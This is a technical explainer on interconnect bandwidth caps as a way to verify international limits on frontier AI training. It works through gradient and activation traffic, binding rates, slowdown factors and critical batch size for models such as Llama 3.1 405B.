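# How low an interconnect bandwidth cap must be to constrain frontier AI training

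## What an interconnect bandwidth cap is and what it is meant to stop

An interconnect bandwidth cap limits how fast AI chips can exchange data with one another. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results back and forth. If the links between the chips are slow enough, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data, and a two-month training run can take many years. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such caps mainly as a way to check compliance with an international agreement. A country or company could show that its chips are running existing models for users, and not training a new frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its day), without showing inspectors its code, its data or the model itself.

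The proposal relies on training needing far more communication between copies of a model than inference does. In training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compute a correction to its weights (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the model does), apply that correction, known as the gradient, and start on the next batch. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users, and it leaves the weights unchanged. When several copies of a model train together, each copy needs the gradients from all the others. Copies that serve users are generally independent and handle separate requests, as *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the networks that join AI chips, notes. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports measurements from two small servers with two chips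 each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers and inference about 10 kilobytes per second, a difference of roughly 100,000 times. Production clusters are much larger, so the exact ratio means little, but the reason for the gap applies at any size.

### Why a training run needs thousands of chips

A training run needs enough chips to meet its memory requirement and enough to finish in a reasonable time, and the second number is far larger. Xu and colleagues calculated both for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The chips have to hold the training state, which consists of the weights, the gradients and other values that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. It takes up about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 terabytes in all, which fits on 102 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Training on the model's 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces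 of words) in 60 days takes about 18,500 H100s, if they sustain 40% of their peak speed. Meta used more than 16,000. The same run would take about thirty years on 102 chips.

Chips have become much faster since then, but the largest runs have grown as well. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the computing power used in those runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade, and they give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

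Developers combine four methods to spread one model over so many chips. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different data and combine their updates. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips, which must repeatedly merge partial results within every layer. Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different chips and passes the intermediate values, called activations, from one group to the next. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, and the tokens' activations travel to them and back. Tensor parallelism is particularly sensitive to slow links and normally stays within the fastest part of the network, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect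 Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). Meta spread each copy of Llama over 128 chips (8-way tensor parallelism times 16-way pipeline parallelism) and trained many copies side by side.

### Chips, racks and the speed of their links

An AI chip, or accelerator, is usually a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip. A server holds several of them, commonly eight in the H100 generation. Servers are stacked in a tall cabinet called a rack, and many racks on a shared network form a cluster. Fast links between GPUs used to stay within a single server, but in NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, they connect all 72 GPUs in a rack. NVIDIA lists the system as in full production and describes a planned Japanese cluster of 27,500 such GPUs, which would fill about 380 racks.

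Inside the rack, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link. Between racks, the data crosses a more ordinary data-centre network, which each GPU reaches through a network adapter. Network engineers count in bits and chip designers in bytes, so comparing the two speeds means converting units, with 8 gigabits per second (8 Gb/s) equal to 1 gigabyte per second (1 GB/s). NVLink figures also add both directions together, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* states, whereas a network adapter's speed usually refers to one direction. A cap is clearer if it counts one direction, so any figure that counts both needs halving first.

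| Link, per GPU | Usual figure | One direction, GB/s | One direction, Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink in a Vera Rubin rack | 3 TB/s, both directions | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| NVLink in a rack of the previous generation (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.8 TB/s, both directions | 900 | 7,200 |
| Network adapter, Vera Rubin | 1.6 Tb/s, one direction | 200 | 1,600 |
| Network adapter, Blackwell Ultra | 800 Gb/s, one direction | 100 | 800 |
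| Typical fast network link in 2024 | 400 Gb/s, one direction | 50 | 400 |

The 3 TB/s figure for NVLink comes from NVIDIA's current specifications; StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gave an earlier figure of 3.6 TB/s. For the network, NVIDIA now lists 0.45 TB/s per GPU combined across both directions, or about 1.8 Tb/s each way, slightly above the adapter's 1.6 Tb/s. By any of these figures, a GPU exchanges data with other GPUs in its rack roughly seven to nine times faster than with the rest of the cluster. The real gap is often wider, because several chips may share one adapter and traffic from the whole cluster shares the same switches.

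### A cap on every link, or a cap around a group

A regulator can cap bandwidth in two places. A per-chip cap limits the total speed of all the links on a chip, including those to its nearest neighbours. The United States used this kind of cap in its 2022 export rules, with a threshold of 600 GB/s. A boundary cap limits the data rate into and out of a group of chips, called a pod, without slowing the links inside it.

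The same number has very different effects in the two designs. Under a per-chip cap of 100 GB/s, each of 128 chips can send 100 GB/s to other chips anywhere in the cluster. A boundary cap of 100 GB/s around those 128 chips leaves each chip less than 0.8 GB/s for traffic outside the pod, while NVLink inside the pod still runs at full speed. A low per-chip cap slows tensor and expert parallelism, but it does not limit how many chips take part in a run. It also slows inference, because a large model has to be spread over several chips even to answer one question. A boundary cap slows only traffic between pods, which in training usually means gradients.

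A boundary cap therefore has two settings, pod size and data rate, and each has little effect without the other. If a pod holds 18,500 H100s, the whole Llama run fits inside it and the data rate at the boundary hardly matters. If pods hold 128, each fits one copy of the model, and the run has to connect about 145 pods. With fewer than 102 chips per pod, the training state of even one copy has to be split across pods. With fewer than 16, the number of H100s Meta uses to run the model at 16-bit precision, the cap starts to impair inference too. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use 128 as their example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly because larger pods run inference more efficiently. They add that pods of only four chips could be used instead to hinder inference on the largest models.

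A limit on pod size that is set in chips loosens as chips improve. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for an H100. By the method of Xu and colleagues, the training state of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on 29 Rubin GPUs, and a single 72-GPU rack would hold two copies. A Rubin GPU's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is also about four times the H100's. A limit in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of H100 chips, would correct for the higher speed but not the larger memory.

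### From the Fixed Set to slower network equipment

The boundary cap first appeared in the governance literature in 2024, when Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed it as the "Fixed Set". In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) described similar "compute caps", with unrestricted links among pre-authorized chips and drastically limited links to all others. They left the right limit to further research. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, still listed pod size and outside bandwidth as open questions.

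In a Fixed Set, each chip may connect only to the other chips in its pod. A root of trust, the protected hardware that the security checks rely on, guards these connections, and a chip that detects altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod stops working. This makes repair difficult, because a pod with fixed membership has no obvious way to admit a replacement chip and large clusters break down often (Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B). O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser variant, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips it may connect to, or the total bandwidth between them. Both variants are vulnerable to a few tampered devices, which could carry averaged gradients between pods if each pod trains a separate copy of a model.

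*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes limits built into the chip, through hard-coding or firmware, from limits imposed in the building, through slow cables or physical separation of pods. Scher and Thiergart take the second approach, which works on chips already in service. Each pod connects to the outside through special network equipment with a physical switch that allows either a normal 400 Gb/s or something like 1 Mb/s, which is enough for a model's text input and output. Because loading a large model at the slow setting would take months, operators could switch to the fast one for short periods, for instance once every 48 hours. Inspectors and security cameras would watch the switch and the cabling. Scher and Thiergart also suggest surrounding each pod with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, since a hidden link at the speed of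 a 5G phone might be enough for the pod to join a training run.

The retrofit is easier to install than the Fixed Set and easier to undo. Scher and Thiergart count this reversibility as an advantage if large training runs later become safe, and as a weakness if a government changes its mind and puts the fast cables back. The two proposals would stop nearly the same activities. Both aim to block a training run that spreads over many pods, whether gradients or activations have to cross the boundary. Both allow text inference and any training small enough to stay inside one pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list the allowance for single-pod training among the method's drawbacks.

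### The slowdown factor

Under either proposal, a large training run is still possible. The pods can exchange everything the run requires, but this takes longer, and a determined developer can wait or use more chips. The slowdown factor is the number of chip-hours a run needs under the cap divided by the number it needs without the cap. Xu and colleagues estimate that the Llama run takes 18,500 chips for 60 days, or about 27 million chip-hours. A slowdown factor of 2 raises that to about 53 million, which means 120 days on the same chips, or 60 days on twice as many if the extra chips do not themselves raise the factor. A state that badly wanted the model would probably accept that. Scher and Thiergart aim for a factor of something like 100, which would stretch the 60 days to more than 16 years on the same chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that training for longer counteracts a cap, but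 do not regard this as a major concern because they expect a reasonable limit to slow training about a hundredfold.

Whether a cap can slow training a hundredfold depends on pod size as well as data rate. A developer with 145 pods of 128 H100s can always train in one pod, where the links are fast, and leave the rest idle. The Llama run then takes about 24 years. So no boundary cap on pods of this size can slow that run by more than a factor of about 145, even if the data rate is zero. With pods of 1,024 chips, the maximum slowdown is a factor of about 18. A hundredfold slowdown requires pods of fewer than about 185 H100s, though the pods can be larger if the run needs more chips.

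Many caps would not slow a developer's training at all. A cap is binding only if it pushes the slowdown factor clearly above 1, and chips can often send data while they compute, so a somewhat slower link may have no effect. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) studied how training and inference on up to 4,096 GPUs respond to changes in the network. They found ranges where extra network performance has little effect and points where speed drops sharply, and these points vary a great deal between workloads. Halving today's link speeds might therefore have no effect on one training run and severely slow another, depending on how much data each has to move and how much computing it does in the meantime.

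## Traffic between copies of a model, and when a cap slows training

If every pod holds a complete copy of the model, the pods exchange almost nothing but gradients. A cap on the bandwidth into and out of each pod slows training when this exchange takes longer than the computation that runs alongside it. Both times are fairly easy to estimate, and comparing them gives the data rate below which a cap slows training.

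### One training step

In each step of data parallelism, every pod runs an equal share of the batch forward through its copy of the model, then works backward through the layers to compute a gradient value for every weight. The pods then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, because all the participants end up with the combined result. Each pod applies the same average to its own weights, which keeps the copies identical.

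The size of the exchange depends on the number of weights, not the amount of text. For Llama 3.1 405B, one set of gradients is about 810 GB at 2 bytes per value. The number of sets a pod sends and receives depends on how the pods average them.

With a central server, each pod sends its gradients to the server and gets the average back, so 810 GB crosses its boundary in each direction per step. Scher and Thiergart base their calculation on this arrangement. The server has to handle the traffic of all the pods, about 104 TB each way per step for 128 pods, so it has to be a machine not subject to a cap.

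Pods arranged in a ring can combine their gradients without a server. Each pod cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are pods, and the pieces are passed around the ring. In the first half of the process, called reduce-scatter, each pod adds its own values to the piece it receives and passes the sum on, until every pod holds the finished total for one piece. In the second half, called all-gather, the finished pieces travel around the ring until every pod has all of them. With N pods, each pod sends and receives 2 × (N − 1)/N sets of gradients, which for 128 pods is about 1.6 TB in each direction. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that this is the minimum if the chips do all the adding themselves. It also notes that network switches that add values in transit can roughly halve this traffic.

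A regulator should therefore assume 810 GB, because a determined developer would choose the arrangement with the least traffic. If inspectors could guarantee that the pods had no access to an uncapped server, the pods would have to use something like the ring, and every data rate derived below would double.

Some common training software sends more than this. In standard data parallelism, every copy keeps the full training state, which wastes a lot of memory. *ZeRO* (2019) introduced a method for dividing that state among the copies in three stages. The first two divide the optimizer values and the gradients without adding traffic. The third, known as ZeRO-3 or fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), also divides the weights. Each chip then has to fetch the weights it lacks before the forward pass, discard them to save memory, and fetch them again for the backward pass. With the reduce-scatter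 of the gradients, each step sends three sets of values, compared with two for a ring. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes ZeRO-3 as inefficient on low-bandwidth systems and with small batches.

A regulator can't rely on this extra traffic, because a developer can avoid it. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory, and the training state of Llama 3.1 405B takes 6.5 TB, so the developer can divide the state among the chips of one pod and keep the fetching inside that pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used ZeRO-3 across both of their servers in their two ordinary training runs, and traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. Some of that traffic was unnecessary, so their measurements are somewhat higher than what training requires.

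### The rate at which a cap starts to bind

The computing time of a step depends on four quantities. A is the number of active weights, meaning those that each token passes through. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, A equals the total number of weights, P. The pod processes t tokens per step, at an achieved speed of F arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). Training takes about 6 operations per active weight and token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. So

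computing time = 6 × A × t / F

If each gradient value takes b bytes, the pod has to send b × P bytes and receive as many. The link keeps up as long as it can move those bytes within the computing time. The cap starts to bind at

binding rate = b × P × F / (6 × A × t)

in bytes per second, in each direction.

For a dense model, P and A cancel, and with 16-bit gradients the binding rate is F / (3 × t). Doubling the number of weights doubles both the gradient data and the time needed to compute each step, so the binding rate doesn't change. It is the same for a dense model of 40 billion weights as for one of 400 billion, provided that the pods are equally fast and process the same number of tokens per step.

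Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the figures needed for Llama 3.1 405B. In the main configuration, 16,384 H100s trained 128 copies of the model, each on 128 chips. Each copy processed 131,072 tokens per step, in 16 sequences of 8,192. Each chip achieved 400 trillion FLOP/s, about 41% of its peak, so a pod of 128 chips achieved 5.12 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The formula then gives a computing time of 6.2 seconds and a binding rate of 130 GB/s per pod. Scher and Thiergart also get 6.2 seconds, and their rate of 131 GB/s differs only because of rounding.

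Two details of the real run change this figure. The factor of 6 leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the model give 2.17 × 10^16 operations per sequence, about 9% more than the rule of 6. If Meta's 400 trillion FLOP/s includes this work, a step took closer to 6.8 seconds, and the binding rate falls to about 120 GB/s. Meta also averaged its gradients at 32-bit precision for numerical stability and used a form of FSDP that fetches the weights once per step. By the ring calculation, this comes to about 2.4 TB per step in each direction, or 390 GB/s per pod. Scher and Thiergart assume 16 bits and a central server because a developer under a cap would try to send less data.

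Even 130 GB/s is a small load for a modern cluster. Spread over 128 chips, it is about 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) per chip, or 2% of the capacity of the 400 Gb/s port on each of Meta's GPUs. Meta's network already had much less capacity at its highest level. GPUs within a group of 3,072 were connected at full speed, but the links between groups could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the GPUs could generate. Training still ran at 41% of peak speed. A cap that cut the speed of ordinary data-centre links by half, or even by a factor of ten, would slow a run like this one very little.

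### How far a lower cap slows the run

When the cap is below the binding rate, the slowdown depends on whether the chips can compute and communicate at the same time. If the overlap is perfect, a step takes as long as the slower of the two, so the slowdown factor is the binding rate divided by the cap, or 1 if the cap is above the binding rate. If there is no overlap, the two times add up, and the slowdown factor is 1 plus the binding rate divided by the cap.

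Real training falls somewhere in between. The backward pass produces the gradients of the last layers first, so software can send those while it computes the rest. Meta's system does this and also fetches weights before it needs them. This overlap is limited because a pod usually works through its share of the batch in several pieces and adds up the gradients, so the totals are final only during the last piece. If the transfer takes longer than that piece, hiding it requires the pods to carry on with slightly outdated weights.

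For Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 H100s, with a central server, the two formulas give these results:

| Cap per pod, each direction | Share per chip | Transfer time per step | Slowdown, perfect overlap | Slowdown, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 GB/s (no cap, 400 Gb/s ports) | 50 GB/s | 0.13 s | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1,300 GB/s | 10 GB/s | 0.62 s | 1 | 1.1 |
| 130 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 6.2 s | 1 | 2 |
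| 13 GB/s | 0.1 GB/s | 62 s | 10 | 11 |
| 1.3 GB/s | 0.01 GB/s | 620 s | 100 | 101 |

Overlap matters most when the cap is near the binding rate, where it can prevent a twofold slowdown. It hardly matters for a cap low enough to be useful in an agreement. A cap of about 13 GB/s per pod slows training tenfold, and a cap of about 1.3 GB/s, roughly the speed of a single 10 Gb/s Ethernet cable shared by all 128 chips, slows it a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart give a similar example, in which a transfer time of 60 seconds lengthens training about tenfold. They recommend a cap of 1 Mb/s, about 10,000 times lower than 1.3 GB/s, because they allow for low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo and for gradient compression.

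The way a regulator measures the data rate can have the same effect as overlap. Without overlap, a pod sends nothing for a while and then everything at once. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that their monitoring tool, which sampled every 15 seconds, showed a flat line of about 2 GB/s when the real traffic consisted of short bursts near the full speed of the link. A limit on the average rate over several minutes would let such bursts through, so the developer would get the result for perfect overlap without overlapping anything.

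### Sparse models, faster chips and more pods

In mixture-of-experts models, P and A no longer cancel, because the pods must average the gradients of all the experts, not only those a token uses. The binding rate is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe the same effect. In their model of training, a network with E experts, of which each token uses one, does 1/E as much computing for the same gradient traffic.

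DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, a ratio of 18. A pod as fast as the Llama pod, with the same number of tokens per step, would finish computing in about 0.6 seconds and then have to exchange 1.34 TB. Its binding rate would be about 2,400 GB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the same model but get only about 130 GB/s in each direction, because they assume a step of 10 seconds. In that time, the Llama pod would process about 2.3 million tokens, nearly 18 times as many as Meta used per step. So a sparse model needs either much faster links or much more text between exchanges. Since many of the strongest current models are sparse, the Llama figures are probably too low for plain data parallelism.

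Faster chips also raise the binding rate, since F is in the numerator. A pod of 128 Rubin GPUs, each about four times as fast as an H100, would need about 520 GB/s for the same run at the same utilization. A fixed cap in GB/s therefore produces a larger slowdown factor as chips improve, because the uncapped run gets faster while the capped run takes no longer than before.

Adding pods has a similar effect if the batch size stays the same, because each pod then gets fewer tokens per step and finishes computing sooner. Meta's figures show this. With 8,192 GPUs and 64 copies, each copy processed 32 sequences per step. A step took about 11.6 seconds, and the binding rate was 70 GB/s. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs and halved each copy's share of the batch, the rate rose to 130 GB/s. With 100,000 H100s and the same batch, the rate would be about 800 GB/s per pod.

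Once a cap binds, adding pods does not speed up the run, at least as long as the batch stays the same. Each step takes as long as moving 810 GB through the boundary, whether there are 50 pods or 500. The Llama run has about 930,000 steps, so it would take 1.8 years at 13 GB/s (62 seconds per step) and 18 years at 1.3 GB/s.

Under a cap of 13 GB/s, with good overlap, about 13 pods complete the run as fast as 128 would, so the developer can use the other 115 for something else, such as several smaller training runs. The slowdown factor of 10 counts the chip-hours of all 128 pods, including those spent waiting. If the developer reassigns the spare pods, the run still takes ten times as long, but few chips are wasted.

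### Larger batches

A developer can respond to a cap by enlarging the batch. If each pod processes ten times as many tokens before exchanging gradients, the binding rate falls to a tenth. The pod needs no extra memory, because it can process the text in pieces and add up the gradients. But a larger batch helps the model learn only up to a point.

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the direction in which the weights should change. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explain that the estimate from a small batch is mostly noise. Doubling a small batch removes enough noise to make each step about twice as useful, so the run needs half as many steps and the same amount of data. With a very large batch the estimate is already nearly exact. Doubling it again doubles the computing per step and barely improves the result. The turning point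 between the two regimes is the critical batch size. In their model, the amount of data needed to reach a given performance is

data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. Larger batches can't reduce the number of steps below that minimum, and each step requires an exchange between copies of the model.

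The cap depends heavily on the critical batch size of a frontier run, which is uncertain. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained about 400 language models of up to 3.3 billion weights and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on model size. Their fitted formula is 0.0471 × D^0.462, where D is the minimum number of training tokens and the result is in sequences of 2,048 tokens. They report that Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found almost the same exponent, 0.47, with a quite different set-up. The formula also fits an older result for a version of the language model BERT trained on 85 billion tokens. It predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens, and in tests of a large-batch method, raising the batch size from 8 to 17 million tokens had given no further speed-up.

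For the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a batch size of about 120 million tokens. Meta's batch was 16.8 million, so there was room for a much larger one. Under the 13 GB/s cap, a developer could make the batch ten times as large. Each pod would then compute for 62 seconds per step, just long enough to hide the transfer. The run would need about 2.1 times as much data as Meta's, so the slowdown factor would be about 2.1 instead of 10. Under the 1.3 GB/s cap, a batch a hundred times as large would reduce the factor from 100 to about 13. To slow a developer who adjusts the batch this way by factors of 10 and 100, the cap would have to be about 1.7 GB/s and 0.16 GB/s per pod, respectively.

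The minimum number of steps also limits how fast a developer with unlimited chips could train. By the same formula, the Llama run needs at least 114,000 steps. At 1.3 GB/s, each step would take more than ten minutes, so the run would take at least two and a quarter years, however many pods the developer used. At 13 GB/s the minimum is under three months, but approaching it would require an enormous number of chips.

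These figures extrapolate well beyond the experiments. The largest dataset Bergsma and colleagues used had about 550 billion tokens, and Llama's was nearly 30 times larger. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit more directly on two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. They took versions of each model saved at different points in training, trained each for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the result. This limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens, the same as Meta's batch. The limit was similar for both models, which supports the finding that model size matters little.

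The two studies define the limit differently, but they do not conflict much for a dataset of OLMo's size. For 600 billion tokens of data, the formula of Bergsma and colleagues gives a limit of about 27 million tokens. The studies may conflict for larger datasets. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the levelling-off they observed is compatible with growth in proportion to the square root of dataset size. If the critical batch size for the Llama run were also only 27 million tokens, larger batches would help much less, and training would slow by a factor of about 4.5 at 13 GB/s and about 39 at 1.3 GB/s. The larger estimate of the critical batch size is the safer assumption for a regulator.

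Developers can also make better use of large batches by changing how they train. Merrill and colleagues started a run of OLMo 1B with a small batch and doubled it twice as the limit rose. The resulting model was slightly better than the original after 43% fewer steps, and therefore 43% fewer gradient exchanges. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, long the standard choice. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), models trained with a newer optimizer called Muon continue to learn well at batch sizes where AdamW becomes inefficient or unstable.

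Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five optimizers, tuning each one separately at every batch size. SOAP was best for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo and Muon. They also found that much of the harm from a large batch can come from a tiny fraction of the directions in which the model can change. When they enlarged the batch sixteenfold mid-run, the model fell behind. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training. The models were small, the runs were short, and the batches were far smaller than those in frontier training. Still, the results suggest that the critical batch size depends partly on the training method, and that a cap calculated for AdamW could be too loose.

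Predictions of the largest possible training runs are just as sensitive to this quantity. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that on ordinary H100 clusters, with no cap, data movement starts to reduce the efficiency of three-month runs at about 2 × 10^28 operations, about 500 times the size of the Llama run. When they replaced their cautious assumption about the growth of batch sizes with a more optimistic one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the estimate rose to 3 × 10^33.

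### Latency

Besides its data rate, a link has a latency, which is the delay before the first byte arrives. Latency hardly matters for data parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that data parallelism incurs it only twice per batch, whereas tensor parallelism incurs it several times in every layer. In Meta's network, the latency was at most tens of microseconds, and a step took 6.2 seconds. Meta placed data parallelism on the longest connections because it tolerates latency.

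Latency limits training, but only for runs far larger than the Llama run. The steps of a run must happen in sequence, as must the computations for a model's layers, however many chips are used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a delay of about 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, half of it inside the chip and half in the network. For a three-month run, this delay starts to reduce efficiency at about 3 × 10^30 operations and makes runs beyond roughly 10^31 impossible. They consider these figures accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. The Llama run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 80,000 times fewer than the lower figure.

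A regulator could not replace the cap with an artificial delay, either. If every message entering or leaving a pod took an extra 0.1 seconds, a 6.2-second training step using a central server would take 0.2 seconds longer, a slowdown of about 3%. The ring's 254 rounds of passing would take an extra 25 seconds, but a developer could switch to the server. Scher and Thiergart note that when the constraint is the data rate instead of the delay, it can become better to split a single model across several pods, because the activations passed between pods can be much smaller than a full set of gradients.

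## Traffic when one model is split across chips

In data parallelism, a pod sends its gradients once per step, no matter how many tokens it has processed. When several chips or pods share one copy of a model, they exchange activations, and the traffic grows with every token. A larger batch therefore does not reduce the traffic per token. The amount of traffic also depends on how the developer divides the model. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, splitting each layer between two pods requires about 500 times as much traffic as giving each pod half of the layers.

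An activation is a list of h numbers that represents one token at one point in the model, where h is the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so one activation takes up about 33 KB at 2 bytes per number. A standard layer has about 12 × h² weights, and Llama's 126 layers fit this rule closely. Training takes 6 operations per weight for each token, or about 72 × h² operations per token in each layer. Traffic grows in proportion to h and computation in proportion to h², so wider models need less bandwidth for the same amount of computing.

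### Tensor parallelism

Under tensor parallelism, the chips in a group must add up their partial results before a layer can continue. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that does this with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each all-reduce covers the full activation of every token, which has h values. With n chips in the group, each chip sends and receives 8 × h × (n − 1)/n values per token and layer, at 2 bytes each.

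Meanwhile, each chip does 1/n of the layer's computing. If it achieves C operations per second, the traffic keeps up with the computation at

rate per chip = 2 × (n − 1) × C / (9 × h)

in bytes per second, in each direction. Adding chips to the group raises the rate, because each chip has less to compute and about as much to send. For 8 H100s at 400 trillion operations per second each and a width of 16,384, the rate is 38 GB/s. With 16 chips it would be about 80 GB/s.

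Overlapping communication with computation helps little here because the next computation needs the merged result, so the chips wait unless the software gives them a second piece of the batch to work on. The delay is tolerable inside a server, where NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction on an H100 and merging adds about 8% to the computing time. Over a 400 Gb/s network adapter (50 GB/s), merging would add about 76%. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server and pipeline parallelism beyond that. In their experiments, poor combinations of the two cut training speed by up to half, even with fast links between servers.

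A cap of 1 Gb/s (0.125 GB/s) on each chip makes the method useless. Eight H100s need about 6 seconds of computing to train on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The 504 all-reduces would take another 32 minutes, so training would slow about 300-fold. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin et al., 2023) estimates that splitting layers at 500 Mb/s becomes practical only at widths above about 65,000, but that estimate is for much slower chips. For two H100s, the formula above gives a minimum width of 1.4 million.

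### Expert parallelism

In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network picks the experts for each token. Under expert parallelism, the token's activation travels to each chosen expert and back in the forward pass, and gradients do the same in the backward pass. Engineers call this exchange an all-to-all, because every chip may have tokens for every other chip.

With k experts per token, this comes to 4 × k × h values per token and expert layer, or 8 × k × h bytes at 16-bit precision, if none of the chosen experts is on the token's own chip. With L expert layers and A active weights,

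rate per chip = 4 × k × h × L × C / (3 × A)

DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, 58 expert layers, 8 routed experts per token and 37 billion active weights. Each token would generate about 27 MB of traffic. A chip as fast as Meta's H100s would need 48 GB/s in each direction, almost the full capacity of a 400 Gb/s adapter. Sending the activations at 8-bit precision would halve the bandwidth needed.

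Developers can reduce the traffic further by limiting how many servers the router can send each token to. If several of a token's experts are in the same server, the activation needs to enter that server only once, and the faster links inside can distribute it. The traffic between servers then depends on how many servers receive the token, not on how many experts it uses. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that DeepSeek-V3 sets such a limit. The same method works at a pod boundary. If two pods divide the experts between them, each token's activation crosses at most once per layer in each direction in the forward pass, and its gradients do the same in the backward pass. That is still 1.7 MB per token each way.

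Each layer must wait for its experts' results, as in tensor parallelism. The chips can work on another part of the batch in the meantime, but this only helps if the exchange takes no longer than the computation.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism needs far less bandwidth because it does not split individual layers. For each token, one activation crosses each boundary between pods in the forward pass, and one gradient of the same size crosses back in the backward pass. That is 2 × h bytes per token in each direction, no matter how many layers the pods hold.

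Suppose two pods of 128 H100s each hold half of Llama 3.1 405B in a pipeline. Together they process about 42,000 tokens per second, and each token sends 33 KB across the boundary in each direction, for a total of 1.4 GB/s each way. If each pod instead held a full copy and they exchanged gradients, they would need 130 GB/s, about 94 times as much. They would exchange 810 GB of gradients for every 262,144 tokens the pair processes, or about 3 MB per token.

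The software can add traffic that the method doesn't need. In a tensor-parallel group of eight chips, every chip ends up with the same activations, and if each sends its own copy to the next server, the same data crosses the link eight times. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this by having each chip send one-eighth of the activations and reassembling them over NVLink in the receiving server. A regulator should assume that a developer does the same.

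Pipeline traffic overlaps well with computation. The software divides the batch into microbatches, and a pod can compute one while it sends the results of another. Parts of the pipeline are still idle at the start and end of each batch. With p stages and m microbatches, this idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful computing time. Developers can shorten it by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, but each token then crosses the boundaries more often. They can also let the stages continue with slightly outdated weights, so that the pipeline never has to drain. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026) found that this method matched ordinary training in models of up to 10 billion weights.

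### Longer pipelines

A pod in the middle of a longer pipeline sends activations to the next pod and gradients to the previous one, so it needs twice the bandwidth of a pod at either end. If a pod achieves F operations per second and holds j layers, the cap on a middle pod starts to bind at

binding rate = F / (18 × j × h)

The fewer layers a pod holds, the more bandwidth it needs. If a developer spread Llama's 126 layers over 126 pods, each pod would finish its one layer so quickly that it would need about 170 GB/s, more than it would need with data parallelism.

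Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. If the 128 pods in Meta's run were arranged as 16 pipelines of 8 pods each, a middle pod would send about 69 GB of activations and activation gradients per step. It would also average the weight gradients for its eighth of the model with the matching pods in the other pipelines, which would add about 101 GB. The total is 170 GB in 6.2 seconds, or 27 GB/s, compared with 130 GB/s for data parallelism alone. Before any of the remedies above, the idle time would be only slightly higher than in Meta's own arrangement (127/128 of the computing time instead of 15/16).

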